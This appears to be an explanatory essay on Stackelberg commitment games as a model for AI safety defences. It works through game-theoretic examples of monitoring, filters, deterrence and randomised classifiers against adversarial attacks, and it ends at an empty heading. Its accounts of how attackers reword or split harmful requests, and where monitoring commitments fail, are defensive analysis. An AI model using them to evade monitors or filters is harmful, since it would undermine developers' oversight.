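# Stackelberg commitment in AI safety: what a defender gains by moving first

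## What does it mean for a defender to lead?

A Stackelberg game is a model of conflict in which one side, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other side, the follower, sees that commitment and then chooses its own. Much AI safety work happens in roughly this order, with the developer as leader and attackers as followers. A developer trains a language model to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a nerve agent, adds a filter and releases it. Attackers then probe the released system by rewording the request, breaking it into harmless-looking pieces or wrapping it in a story, and they keep using whatever gets an answer.

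Moving first may not put the developer at a disadvantage, even though the attacker can adapt while the developer's choice stays fixed. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a player who commits first, possibly to a randomised strategy, can do at least as well as in a game where both sides choose at once. But the proof assumes that the leader can really commit and that the follower reacts in a particular way, and it is not obvious that an AI developer and its attackers meet these conditions. Explaining these assumptions takes a few definitions and one small game.

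### Players, payoffs and strategies

The defender protects an AI system and is usually the company that develops or deploys it. The attacker tries to make the system cause or assist harm. A released model has many attackers, and the theory allows for this. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes the standard setting as one in which a leader makes a commitment that one or more followers observe. A single attacker is enough to explain the basic ideas.

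A player's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. The defender's payoff falls when attackers do more harm, when the defender spends more money on testing, and when its model wrongly refuses more harmless requests. A pure strategy is a single action, such as sending every conversation through a second, slower filter. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as sending each conversation through that filter with probability one third. When any player uses a mixed strategy, payoffs are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

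A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, both players choose without seeing the other's choice, and each one's strategy is a best response to the other's. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about Nash equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all keep believing it. A game can have several Nash equilibria. The natural baseline for a leader's payoff is its Nash payoff, which is what it could expect if it could not move first.

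Attacks on AI systems are mostly general-sum games, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, as it must in a zero-sum game. For example, an attacker who spends a week on a model and gets nowhere loses that time, but the developer does not gain it. This leaves room for deterrence, which means making an attack not worth the effort, so that the attacker's best response is not to try.

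Developers also use red-teaming, in which people or other models attack the developer's own system to find its failures before real attackers do. In the terms above, red-teaming is partly a way to estimate the follower's best response while the leader can still change its strategy.

### From duopoly to bargaining

The model comes from the economics of markets with two sellers. In Cournot's nineteenth-century duopoly model, two firms choose at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. In *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg changed only the order of moves, so that one firm sets its quantity first and the other sees it before choosing its own.

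Suppose the price is 5,000 minus total output, and each unit costs 1,000 to make. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If firm 1 instead chooses a quantity q first, firm 2's best response is (4,000 − q)/2. Firm 1 can anticipate this response, so it expects a profit of q(4,000 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 2,000. Firm 2 then produces 1,000. The leader earns 2 million and the follower 1 million.

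The leader benefits from being unable to change its output later, even though it will want to. Once firm 2 has settled on 1,000 units, firm 1 would earn more by cutting back to 1,500 (2.25 million rather than 2 million). But if firm 2 expected this cut, it would produce more than 1,000 in the first place, and repeating this reasoning leads both firms back to the Cournot quantities.

The American economist Thomas Schelling extended this idea beyond the theory of markets in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in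 total than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

Schelling also saw that the seller could undo this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. A commitment that someone can easily undo is weak, even if it looks like a contract. He noted too that both sides may be able to commit. If buyer and seller each post a binding letter naming a price before either letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible prices and make no sale.

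In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling traced the idea to graduate school, where he had read reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book. The idea still had a large influence on formal theory. The cooperative game theory of the 1950s had assumed that players could make firm commitments. Myerson recounts that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to make Nash equilibrium the standard tool, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make such commitments.

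### A game with four outcomes

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a two-by-two game to illustrate most of the important points about leading. The leader picks a row, up (U) or down (D), and the follower picks a column, left (L) or right (R). Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move simultaneously, U gives the leader 1 more than D whatever the follower does (1 against 0 in the left column, 3 against 2 in the right), so the leader plays U. The follower expects this and plays L, which earns 1 rather than 0. Both players get 1, and (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium.

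If the row player (the leader) commits to D and the column player (the follower) sees this, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 2. Committing to D doubles the leader's payoff, even though D is worse for it in every column, because the commitment changes which column the follower chooses.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture that plays U with probability p and D with probability 1 − p. The follower then expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is the better reply as long as p is below one half. While the follower plays R, the leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. This is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half.

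The numbers fit an AI example reasonably well. Let D be monitoring that catches attackers only after the damage, and U be no monitoring. Let L be an attack, and R be leaving the system alone. Monitoring lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whatever happens, and an attack lowers it by 2. The attacker prefers to attack an unmonitored system and to leave a monitored one alone. A defender who decides day by day will never find monitoring worthwhile, and attackers will realise this and attack. If the defender commits to monitoring, attackers will leave the system alone, and committing to monitor slightly more than half the time is enough.

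Announcing D without committing to it does not work. If the follower believed the announcement and played R, the leader could switch to U and collect 3 instead of 2. The leader would also gain by switching if the follower played L. The follower knows this, so it ignores the announcement and plays L, and both get 1. Schelling (1980) gives the general reason why talk is no substitute for moves in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A move changes the game by incurring visible costs or risks, or by narrowing what the player can do afterwards. Talk usually does neither, unless it is a promise or threat that somebody can enforce.

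Committing to a mixture is also different from tossing a coin to decide what to commit to. Suppose the leader tosses a coin, commits to U on heads and D on tails, and shows the follower the result. On heads the follower plays L and the leader gets 1. On tails the follower plays R and the leader gets 2. The average is 1.5, less than the 2 from committing to D outright. As Conitzer points out, a leader never gains from randomising this way, because the follower reacts to the result of the toss. With a committed mixture, the follower knows the odds but has to choose before learning the result. In the monitoring example, attackers may know that the defender reviews 51 per cent of conversations, but they must not be able to tell whether it will review theirs.

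### When the follower is indifferent

At exactly p = 0.5, the follower expects 0.5 from either column and is indifferent between them, but the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays R and only 0.5 if the follower plays L. The leader's expected payoff from its best commitment therefore depends on how we assume the follower breaks ties.

Under the strong, or optimistic, convention, an indifferent follower picks the reply that the leader prefers. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment under that convention, together with the follower's reply. In Conitzer's game, the leader commits to the half-and-half mixture and the follower replies with R. Under the weak, or pessimistic, convention, an indifferent follower picks the reply that is worst for the leader. This makes half-and-half a bad choice, and the leader should instead choose a mixture close to it that makes the follower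 strictly prefer R. The leader's expected payoff can then get arbitrarily close to 2.5 but cannot reach it.

Theorists mostly use the strong convention, and *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) explains a result that supports this choice. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that for almost all games, the highest payoff a leader can get under this optimistic tie-breaking equals the payoff it can approach under pessimistic tie-breaking. The convention therefore rarely changes the value of leading, but it can lead to a commitment that Bulinski and colleagues call unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

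In Conitzer's game, as long as the follower strictly prefers R, the leader earns a little more by moving probability from D to U. Its best commitment therefore moves probability until the follower is indifferent between its replies. In zero-sum games, however, the follower's choice at a tie doesn't affect the leader, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

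Setting p just below the tie is enough mathematically but gives little protection in practice. At p = 0.49, a follower who plays L by mistake or out of spite loses only 0.02, while the leader loses 2. At p = 0.3, the leader expects 2.3 instead of 2.49, but the follower would lose 0.4 by the same mistake, so an attentive follower is much less likely to make it. For a defender who randomises, this margin probably matters more than the last few hundredths of payoff.

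### Four conditions for a leader's advantage

The leader's gain in Conitzer's game rests on four conditions, and dropping any one of them can wipe it out.

1. The commitment binds. If the leader can go back to U after the follower has moved, it will, and the follower will plan on it. The payoff is 1 again.

2. The follower observes the commitment. A leader who commits to D in secret, against a follower who expects U, meets L and gets 0. That is less than it would have had without committing. For a mixture, the follower has to observe the probabilities but not the action that comes up.

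3. The follower best-responds. The leader picked its strategy for the reply that the strategy makes profitable, and a follower who is careless, stubborn or vindictive may not give that reply.

4. The leader can predict the best response, which means knowing roughly what the follower wants. Change one number in the table, so that the follower gets 2 rather than 1 when U meets L. The follower now plays R only if p is below one third. A leader who still believes the old table and commits to p = 0.49 meets L and gets 0.49, about half its Nash payoff. Schelling thought this kind of ignorance was the normal case in conflicts that matter, because the opponent is so often a wholly different kind of person. The father of a kidnapped boy, he wrote, will not get far by asking himself what ransom he would settle for if he were the kidnapper.

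## Why does a leader do at least as well as under Nash play?

Four conditions must hold: the commitment binds, the follower sees it, the follower best-responds to it, and the leader is right about the follower's payoffs. Then in any two-player game with finitely many actions, the leader's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. This is because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the Nash equilibrium, and the follower's Nash strategy is still a best response. If the follower has other best responses, the guarantee depends on it choosing the one that is best for the leader, which strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes.

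### Copying the Nash strategy

Take any Nash equilibrium, and call the leader's strategy in it x and the follower's y.

1. The leader can commit to x, since moving first takes none of its strategies away.

2. The follower sees x and plays a best response. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, y is a best response to x. If it is the only one, the follower plays y.

3. The leader therefore receives its Nash payoff.

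4. The leader's best commitment is at least as good as x, so it yields at least the Nash payoff too.

The argument works for every Nash equilibrium, including the one the leader likes most. In Conitzer's game, copying the Nash strategy means committing to U. The follower replies with L, and the leader gets the Nash payoff of 1. The leader can do better by committing to D or to the half-and-half mixture.

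Step 2 covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the follower has a single best response to x, it plays that action with probability 1. The leader nearly always has a single best action against that response, so it has no reason to mix. The four steps therefore deal mainly with equilibria in pure strategies. When the leader's Nash strategy is mixed, the follower is usually indifferent between several replies, and the proof needs a rule for which one it picks.

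### Breaking ties

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) handles ties between the follower's best responses with the strong convention, under which the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. If x is the leader's Nash strategy, the follower's Nash strategy y is either one of the best responses to x or a mixture of them. The leader's Nash payoff is therefore an average of its payoffs against those responses. When the leader commits to x, the follower's choice gives it the highest of those payoffs, which is at least as large as the average.

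But an attacker has no reason to break ties in the leader's favor, and the tied reply that is worst for the leader can give it much less than its Nash payoff.

The leader can usually break the tie itself. Suppose x leaves the follower indifferent between several best replies, including j, the one the leader wants, and suppose j is the follower's only best response to some other strategy, x′. The leader can commit to playing x with probability 1 − α and x′ with probability α. The follower's expected payoff from each reply is then a weighted average of its payoffs against x and x′, so j is the only best response for any α above zero. As α shrinks, the leader's payoff approaches what it would get from x if the follower broke the tie in the leader's favor.

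Von Stengel and Zamir call a reply inducible if some commitment makes it the follower's only best response. A reply is not inducible exactly when another reply, or some mixture of other replies, gives the follower at least as high a payoff whatever the leader does. The next game has a reply that is not inducible. It has the form of a game that Bulinski and colleagues analyse, with small numbers filled in. The leader's payoff is listed first.

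| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower gets 1 from either column. A friendly follower then picks Right, which gives the leader 2, and an unfriendly one picks Left, which gives the leader 1. The leader can't make Right more attractive to the follower, because the only change it can make is to put some probability on Top. That makes Left strictly better for the follower and leaves the leader with less than 1. The most the leader can guarantee itself is therefore 1.

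### The interval from L to H

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, the published version of their 2004 report, give a general result that covers games like this one. Write u(x, j) for the leader's payoff when it commits to x and the follower replies with j. Two numbers matter:

- H is the highest value of u(x, j) over all commitments x and all best responses j to x. It is the leader's payoff when ties go its way.
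- L is the highest value that the leader can reach, or get as close to as it likes, under the weak convention, when ties go against it.

If the follower may break ties in any way, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs fill the interval from L to H. H is at least as high as the leader's best Nash payoff, and L is at least as high as its worst. In almost all games (called generic games), L equals H, so the leader has a single equilibrium payoff that is at least as high as every Nash payoff, and we don't need to assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. These results are for two players, and most of them fail with three or more.

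In the game above, L is 1 and H is 2. The lowest Nash payoff, from Bottom and Left, is also 1, so L is at least as high as that payoff, but it is not as high as every Nash payoff. Suppose the players move simultaneously, the leader plays Bottom, and the follower plays each column half the time. The leader expects 1.5 from either row and the follower expects 1 from either column, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It gives the leader more than the 1 it can count on when it moves first.

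L can never fall below the lowest Nash payoff. The argument here excludes games in which two replies are exact duplicates for the follower, which need a longer proof. If we remove the follower's non-inducible replies one at a time, the smaller game still has a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium of the full game, because other replies match or beat each removed one, so the follower gains nothing by going back to it. Every reply the follower uses in this equilibrium is inducible. The leader can therefore commit to its equilibrium strategy, shifted slightly so that the follower strictly prefers whichever of these replies is best for the leader. This gives the leader at least its equilibrium payoff, minus an arbitrarily small amount.

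H is also at least as high as the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger result. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. We can group the draws by the action the mediator recommends to the follower. Within the group for an action j, j must be a best response to the distribution of the leader's actions, or the follower would disobey. The leader's overall payoff is an average over these groups, so at least one group gives the leader that average or more. If the leader commits to the distribution of its actions in that group, without the mediator, the follower's recommended action is still a best response, so H is at least as high as the leader's payoff in that group.

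*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) describes L as what a leader can secure if the other player maximises its own payoff. A leader who wants a guarantee against any behaviour can secure only its maximin payoff, the best worst case over everything the follower could do, which can be far lower than L.

### The inspector's gain

Von Stengel and Zamir illustrate their result with an inspection game. An inspector decides whether to inspect, and an inspectee decides whether to comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first.

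| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Inspection | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

The inspector's best outcome is compliance without an inspection. An inspection lowers its payoff by 1 if the inspectee complies, and limits the damage if the inspectee cheats. The inspectee gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if the inspector catches it.

This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee cheats, and the inspector then wants to inspect. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, and the inspector would then rather not inspect. So in equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

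Let p be the probability of inspection. Cheating gives the inspectee (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p, and complying gives it 0. These are equal at p = 1/10.

Let q be the probability of cheating. The inspector's expected payoff is −10q without an inspection and −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q with one. Both equal −2 at q = 1/5.

Under Nash play, the inspector inspects a tenth of the time, the inspectee cheats a fifth of the time, and the inspector gets a payoff of −2.

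Now suppose the inspector commits to p first. If p is below 1/10, the inspectee cheats and the inspector gets −10 + 4p, which is below −9.6. If p is above 1/10, the inspectee complies and the inspector gets −p. At p = 1/10 the inspectee is indifferent. If it complies when indifferent, the inspector's best commitment is p = 1/10, which yields −1/10. Otherwise, the inspector can commit to a p slightly above 1/10 and get almost as much.

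The inspector inspects a tenth of the time both as leader and under Nash play. At that rate, its expected payoff is −0.1 if the inspectee complies and −9.6 if the inspectee cheats. The inspectee always complies when the inspector leads, but cheats a fifth of the time under Nash play. That lowers the inspector's expected payoff by a fifth of the difference, or 1.9, from −0.1 to −2.

The inspectee gains nothing from that cheating, since its expected payoff is 0 either way. It cheats under Nash play because full compliance could not last. An inspector who expected compliance would stop inspecting, and the inspectee would then cheat. The inspectee therefore has to cheat just often enough to keep inspection worthwhile. Once the inspector has committed to inspecting a tenth of the time, it inspects at that rate even if it expects compliance, so the cheating can stop. The inspector gains without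 making the inspectee worse off.

Commitment also reduces what the inspectee needs to know. Under Nash play, its cheating rate of 1/5 depends on the inspector's payoffs, which it may not know. As a follower, it needs to know only the inspection rate and its own payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues make this point about attackers in general, and suspect it is partly why applied security researchers prefer the Stackelberg model.

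*On the commitment value* also shows that the inspector's gain is an instance of a more general result. The result holds for non-degenerate games, a condition that excludes accidental ties like the one in the Top and Bottom game. If both players use all their actions in a Nash equilibrium, a leader can do strictly better by committing, unless its Nash strategy is already a maximin strategy. The inspector's maximin strategy is to inspect every time, with a worst case of −6. Its Nash strategy is different, so it can gain by committing.

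The same work proves that if a leader's best commitment is a single action, some Nash equilibrium gives the leader the same payoff. Suppose the follower has only one best response to that action. If another action did better against this response, the leader could gain by shifting a little probability to it without changing the follower's choice, so the original commitment would not have been the best. The committed action must therefore be a best response to the follower's, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. It follows that if the best commitment earns the leader more than any Nash equilibrium, it must be a mixture of actions.

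Such a mixture leaves the inspectee indifferent between cheating and complying, so a safety margin is worth having here, as it was in Conitzer's game. An inspector who inspects 11 per cent of the time gets −0.11, but at 9 per cent the inspectee cheats and the inspector gets −9.64. Even inspecting every time gives −1, which is half the loss under Nash play.

The leader's payoff often drops sharply if the follower breaks a tie between replies against the leader. Bulinski and colleagues draw the leader's payoffs at random from the range −W to W and ask how often the best commitment is a mixture at which this drop is no more than some small amount Δ. For large W, the probability is at most proportional to Δ/W.

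### When the defender cannot make the small change

The tie-breaking argument works only if the leader has a nearby strategy that makes the follower strictly prefer the reply the leader wants. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, point out that a defender with limited resources may not have one.

In a security game, the defender spreads limited protection over a set of targets and the attacker picks one to attack. Often a guard has to cover several targets together, as when an air marshal flies a route of connecting flights and cannot skip the one in the middle. A defender that wants the attacker to prefer a particular target would normally protect that target a little less. But if one patrol covers several targets, the defender has to protect all of them less.

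One example has four targets and a single patrol, which can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if uncovered / covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered / covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

The defender gains a lot from catching the attacker at target 2. Let c be the probability that the patrol covers the first three targets. Attacking targets 1, 2 and 3 gives the attacker 1 − 2c, 2(1 − 2c) and 3(1 − 2c) respectively. At c = 1/2 all three are worth 0 and target 4 is worth −2, so the attacker is indifferent between the first three. Under the strong convention it attacks target 2, where the defender's expected payoff is 50.

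Target 2 is never the attacker's only best response, so the defender can't induce the attacker to choose it by changing c slightly. If c is slightly below 1/2, the attacker strictly prefers target 3. If c is slightly above 1/2, the attacker's payoffs from all three targets are negative, and target 1 is the least bad. Near c = 1/2, the defender can therefore count on a payoff of only about 0, compared with 50 in the strong equilibrium.

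The defender can do better by setting c just above 9/14. The attacker then strictly prefers target 4, which the patrol covers with probability just under 5/14, and the defender expects about 8.8.

The general theorem still holds in this game. The defender gets 27/35, or about 0.77, in the only Nash equilibrium, and H = 50 and L ≈ 8.8 are both higher. But a defender who sets c = 1/2, as in the strong equilibrium, gets 0 if the attacker chooses target 1 or 3, which is less than the Nash payoff. So the objection doesn't refute the claim that leading benefits the defender, though it does show that the strategy that achieves H may be a bad one to use.

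A developer could plausibly face the same constraint. If one filter screens several kinds of dangerous request, the developer may be unable to loosen it for one kind without loosening it for the others.

### The inducible equilibrium

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is to judge each strategy by its utility guarantee. This is the best payoff that the defender can secure by playing something arbitrarily close to the strategy, with all remaining ties going against it. An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment with the highest guarantee, and the payoff it guarantees is L. It always exists, and the defender can find it in three steps:

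1. For each target, look for the commitment that makes it better for the attacker than every other target by the widest margin. The target is inducible if this margin is above zero.

2. For each inducible target, find the defender's best commitment among those to which attacking that target is a best response.

3. Choose the commitment with the highest payoff.

Targets that look identical to the attacker count as one, and the defender assumes the attacker will choose whichever of them is worst for the defender. In tests on random games, the procedure took only slightly more computing time than finding a strong equilibrium.

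The correction is unnecessary if a patrol can skip any stop on its route. The defender can then lower its protection of one target without changing its protection of the others. Guo and colleagues prove that, in this case, every strong equilibrium in which the attacked target has some protection is also an inducible equilibrium.

To see how often the problem arises otherwise, they generated random games in ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols. In 18 to 38 per cent of the games, depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the defender could guarantee. In 4 to 14 per cent, another commitment guaranteed the defender more than the strong equilibrium commitment did.

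These percentages probably overstate how often exact failures occur. The failure depends on a coincidence among the payoffs, and the random payoffs were whole numbers from −5 to 5, which make coincidences common. In the example with four targets, the attacker's payoffs at target 2 are exactly halfway between those at targets 1 and 3. If an uncovered target 2 is worth 2.01 to the attacker instead of 2, the defender can induce an attack on it and secure about 50. If it is worth 1.99, the attacker never has a reason to choose target 2, and the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium is no longer 50. If payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution, exact failures would have probability zero even with constrained patrols.

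But this is little help to a defender, who has to estimate the attacker's payoffs and will rarely know them to within one part in two hundred. Even if 2.01 is correct, the attacker prefers target 2 only when c is between about 49.75 and 50.25 per cent. That narrow range is enough for the inducible equilibrium because it assumes a perfectly rational attacker who acts on the smallest difference in payoff.

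*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) drops that assumption. The follower may choose any reply whose payoff is within a margin δ of its best, and the leader plans for the worst of these. In the inspection game with δ = 0.5, the inspector must inspect about 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, and its payoff falls from −0.10 to about −0.15. This small reduction protects it against a loss of more than 9. The calculation is harder in larger games, and Bulinski and colleagues warn that such methods do not scale.

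## When does leading gain the defender nothing, or hurt?

A theorem guarantees that a player does at least as well by leading as under simultaneous Nash play, but the player might do better still by following. In some games, each player would rather the other went first.

In price competition, for example, a firm can earn more by leading than by moving simultaneously, but still more by following. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one firm sets its price first, its best choice is about 4.29, and its rival then does best to charge about 4.07. The leader earns 32.1, and the follower, by undercutting it, earns 33.2.

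In the inspection game, by contrast, the inspector would rather lead. If the inspectee committed first, it would cheat just under a fifth of the time, too rarely to make inspection worthwhile. The inspector's payoff would then be about −2, compared with about −0.1 as leader.

A developer that waits for an attack and then patches it is a follower. The theorem does not imply that it would do better by committing to a fixed defence.

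### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response to any commitment is the one that gives the leader the lowest payoff. A leader who can randomise therefore commits to the mixed strategy with the highest worst-case payoff and gets that payoff, its maximin value v.

In a zero-sum game, the leader's Nash payoff is also v, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. The Nash payoff can't be higher, because the follower's Nash strategy is the worst reply for the leader, and no leader strategy has a worst case better than v. It can't be lower, because the leader could switch to its maximin strategy and get at least v whatever the follower did. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the same player would also get v by moving second, so the order of moves makes no difference.

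The inspector gained by leading because doing so removed cheating that lowered its payoff by 1.9 and gained the inspectee nothing. A zero-sum game has no such waste to remove, because whatever one side loses, the other gains. So when a method trains a language model against an attacker whose reward is exactly the defender's loss, leading by itself gains the defender nothing. The defender doesn't lose anything by publishing its probabilities either.

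### Two filters and two attacks

The minimax result requires mixed strategies. Suppose a developer can run only one of two filters on each request. Filter 1 stops only attack 1, and filter 2 stops only attack 2. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Filter 2 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of matching pennies. If the developer commits to a single filter and the attacker sees which, the attacker uses the attack that filter misses, and the developer gets −1. If the developer picks a filter by coin toss for each request and hides the result, either attack works half the time and the developer gets −1/2, which is also its Nash payoff. If it could see the attack before choosing a filter, it would get 0.

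A leader who can commit only to a pure strategy can do worse than under Nash play. The first step in the theorem's proof is for the leader to commit to its Nash strategy, which this leader can't do if that strategy is mixed.

A pure commitment can help the defender. An inspector who commits to inspecting every time does better than in Nash equilibrium, because cheating becomes unprofitable. Committing to a single filter doesn't deter the attacker in this way, because some attack always remains profitable.

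### Attackers who coordinate

The theorem also covers only two-player games. Von Stengel and Zamir show that a leader facing a team can do worse than under simultaneous play, because the leader's commitment helps the team coordinate.

A small game shows how this can happen. A defender can watch one of two components, A or B. Two attackers each pick a component, and they succeed only if they pick the same one and the defender is watching the other. The defender loses 1 if they succeed. If all three choose at once, the best equilibrium for the attackers is the one where each player chooses A or B with equal probability. The attackers then match half the time, and the defender is watching the wrong component in half of those cases, so the attack succeeds with probability 1/4.

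If the defender commits to watching A with a probability that both attackers can see, the attackers can agree to hit whichever component it watches less, and they succeed at least half the time. The defender's payoff then falls from −1/4 to at best −1/2.

Under simultaneous play, the attackers can't settle on A, because a defender who expected that would watch A. They have to be unpredictable to the defender, and if they can't communicate privately, that makes them unpredictable to each other too. Once the defender has committed, the attackers can plan openly. If they could share a secret coin toss, they would succeed half the time whether the defender led or moved simultaneously, so leading would leave the defender no worse off.

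People who post working attacks on a public forum are in a similar position. Their posts help other attackers and also warn the defender, but the warning is no use if the model is fixed and the defender can't react.

Sharing also weakens deterrence. Suppose breaking a model takes 40 hours and each attacker would spend at most 10 hours to succeed. None would try alone, but five who split the work would each spend only 8 hours. The theorem still holds for any number of attackers if they don't affect each other's payoffs in ways like these.

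### A deployed model is close to a pure commitment

A deployed language model mostly resembles the single filter. The developer trains one set of weights and serves it to everybody until the next update. Attackers can learn what gets through by trying prompts, without reading the weights. The model usually generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, but an attacker who is refused can ask again and get a fresh draw.

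The obvious remedy is to add randomness on purpose. Researchers tried this several years ago to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered in small ways that people can't see but that make a classifier mislabel them. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker also incurs a small penalty for the changes it makes. They proved that the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which means that training a classifier against the best attack on it always makes it vulnerable to some other attack.

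They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, there is a mixture that beats it. To build the mixture, they find the best attack on the classifier, then the best classifier against that attack, and choose between the two classifiers at random. Attacks that work on one tend to fail on the other. In their toy example, an attacker can flip 8 points against the original classifier and 7 after retraining, but only 6.5 on average against a mixture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they reported 55 per cent accuracy under attack for a mixture, compared with 42 per cent for a single classifier trained on adversarial examples.

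*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomise too. The textbook minimax theorem doesn't directly apply to this game because there are infinitely many strategies, but the paper proves a version that does. So an attacker who sees the best mixture of classifiers can do no more damage than one who has to choose its attack first.

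Their example contains a game of matching pennies. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and sit at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other outputs +1 only to the right of 1/2. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input by moving the outer inputs to 0 and the inputs at 0 to the side where the classifier outputs +1. If the defender picks a classifier by coin toss, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0 and is wrong half the time, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

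Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of classifiers on CIFAR-10 that beat a single classifier by only a little over one percentage point. Training two models took about four times as long as training one, and the team cautioned that precise conclusions were hard to draw.

### The gain disappears under a better attack

The larger gain that Pinot and colleagues reported did not hold up. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the usual attack on a mixture is flawed. It follows the average of the classifiers' losses, which amounts to attacking a classifier that may not be in the mixture, and it can miss a change that would fool one of the real ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps each change that doesn't make things worse for the attacker.

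With one small network, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1 per cent under the old attack to 40.7 per cent under the new one. The single classifier scored 45.7 per cent. The mixture was also less accurate than the single classifier with four other network designs and on three other image datasets. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixing probability in the first case, the best choice was to use the single classifier every time.

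In Stackelberg terms, the earlier experiments had measured the leader's payoff against a follower who did not best-respond. Pinot and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it assumes an exact best response to the attack, which training only approximates. But the episode is a good reason to distrust any reported benefit from randomising until someone has built an attack for that particular mixture.

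*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes "conflicting findings" in the literature on whether randomising helps. It gives the conditions under which a mixture of classifiers is more robust than every classifier in the set it draws from. It also proves that when there are only two classes, some deterministic classifier, possibly outside that set, is at least as robust as the mixture.

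In Meunier and colleagues' example, one such classifier ignores its input and always answers −1. It is wrong half the time, attacked or not, which is better than the mixture's error rate of 3/4 under attack. But when nobody is attacking, its error rate is 1/2 instead of 1/4. The equivalent for a language model would be to refuse everything.

A more attractive option for the developer with two filters is to pay to run both on every request. This is a pure strategy that stops both attacks even though everyone can see it, but it takes more computing time and refuses more harmless requests. In practice, widening the set of fixed defences in this way may well help more than randomising over a narrow set.

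The two-class result covers a filter that either allows or blocks a request, but not a model that can give many different answers. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) found that randomisation can play a "crucial role" when there are more than two classes, so the theoretical question is still partly open.

### Free retries

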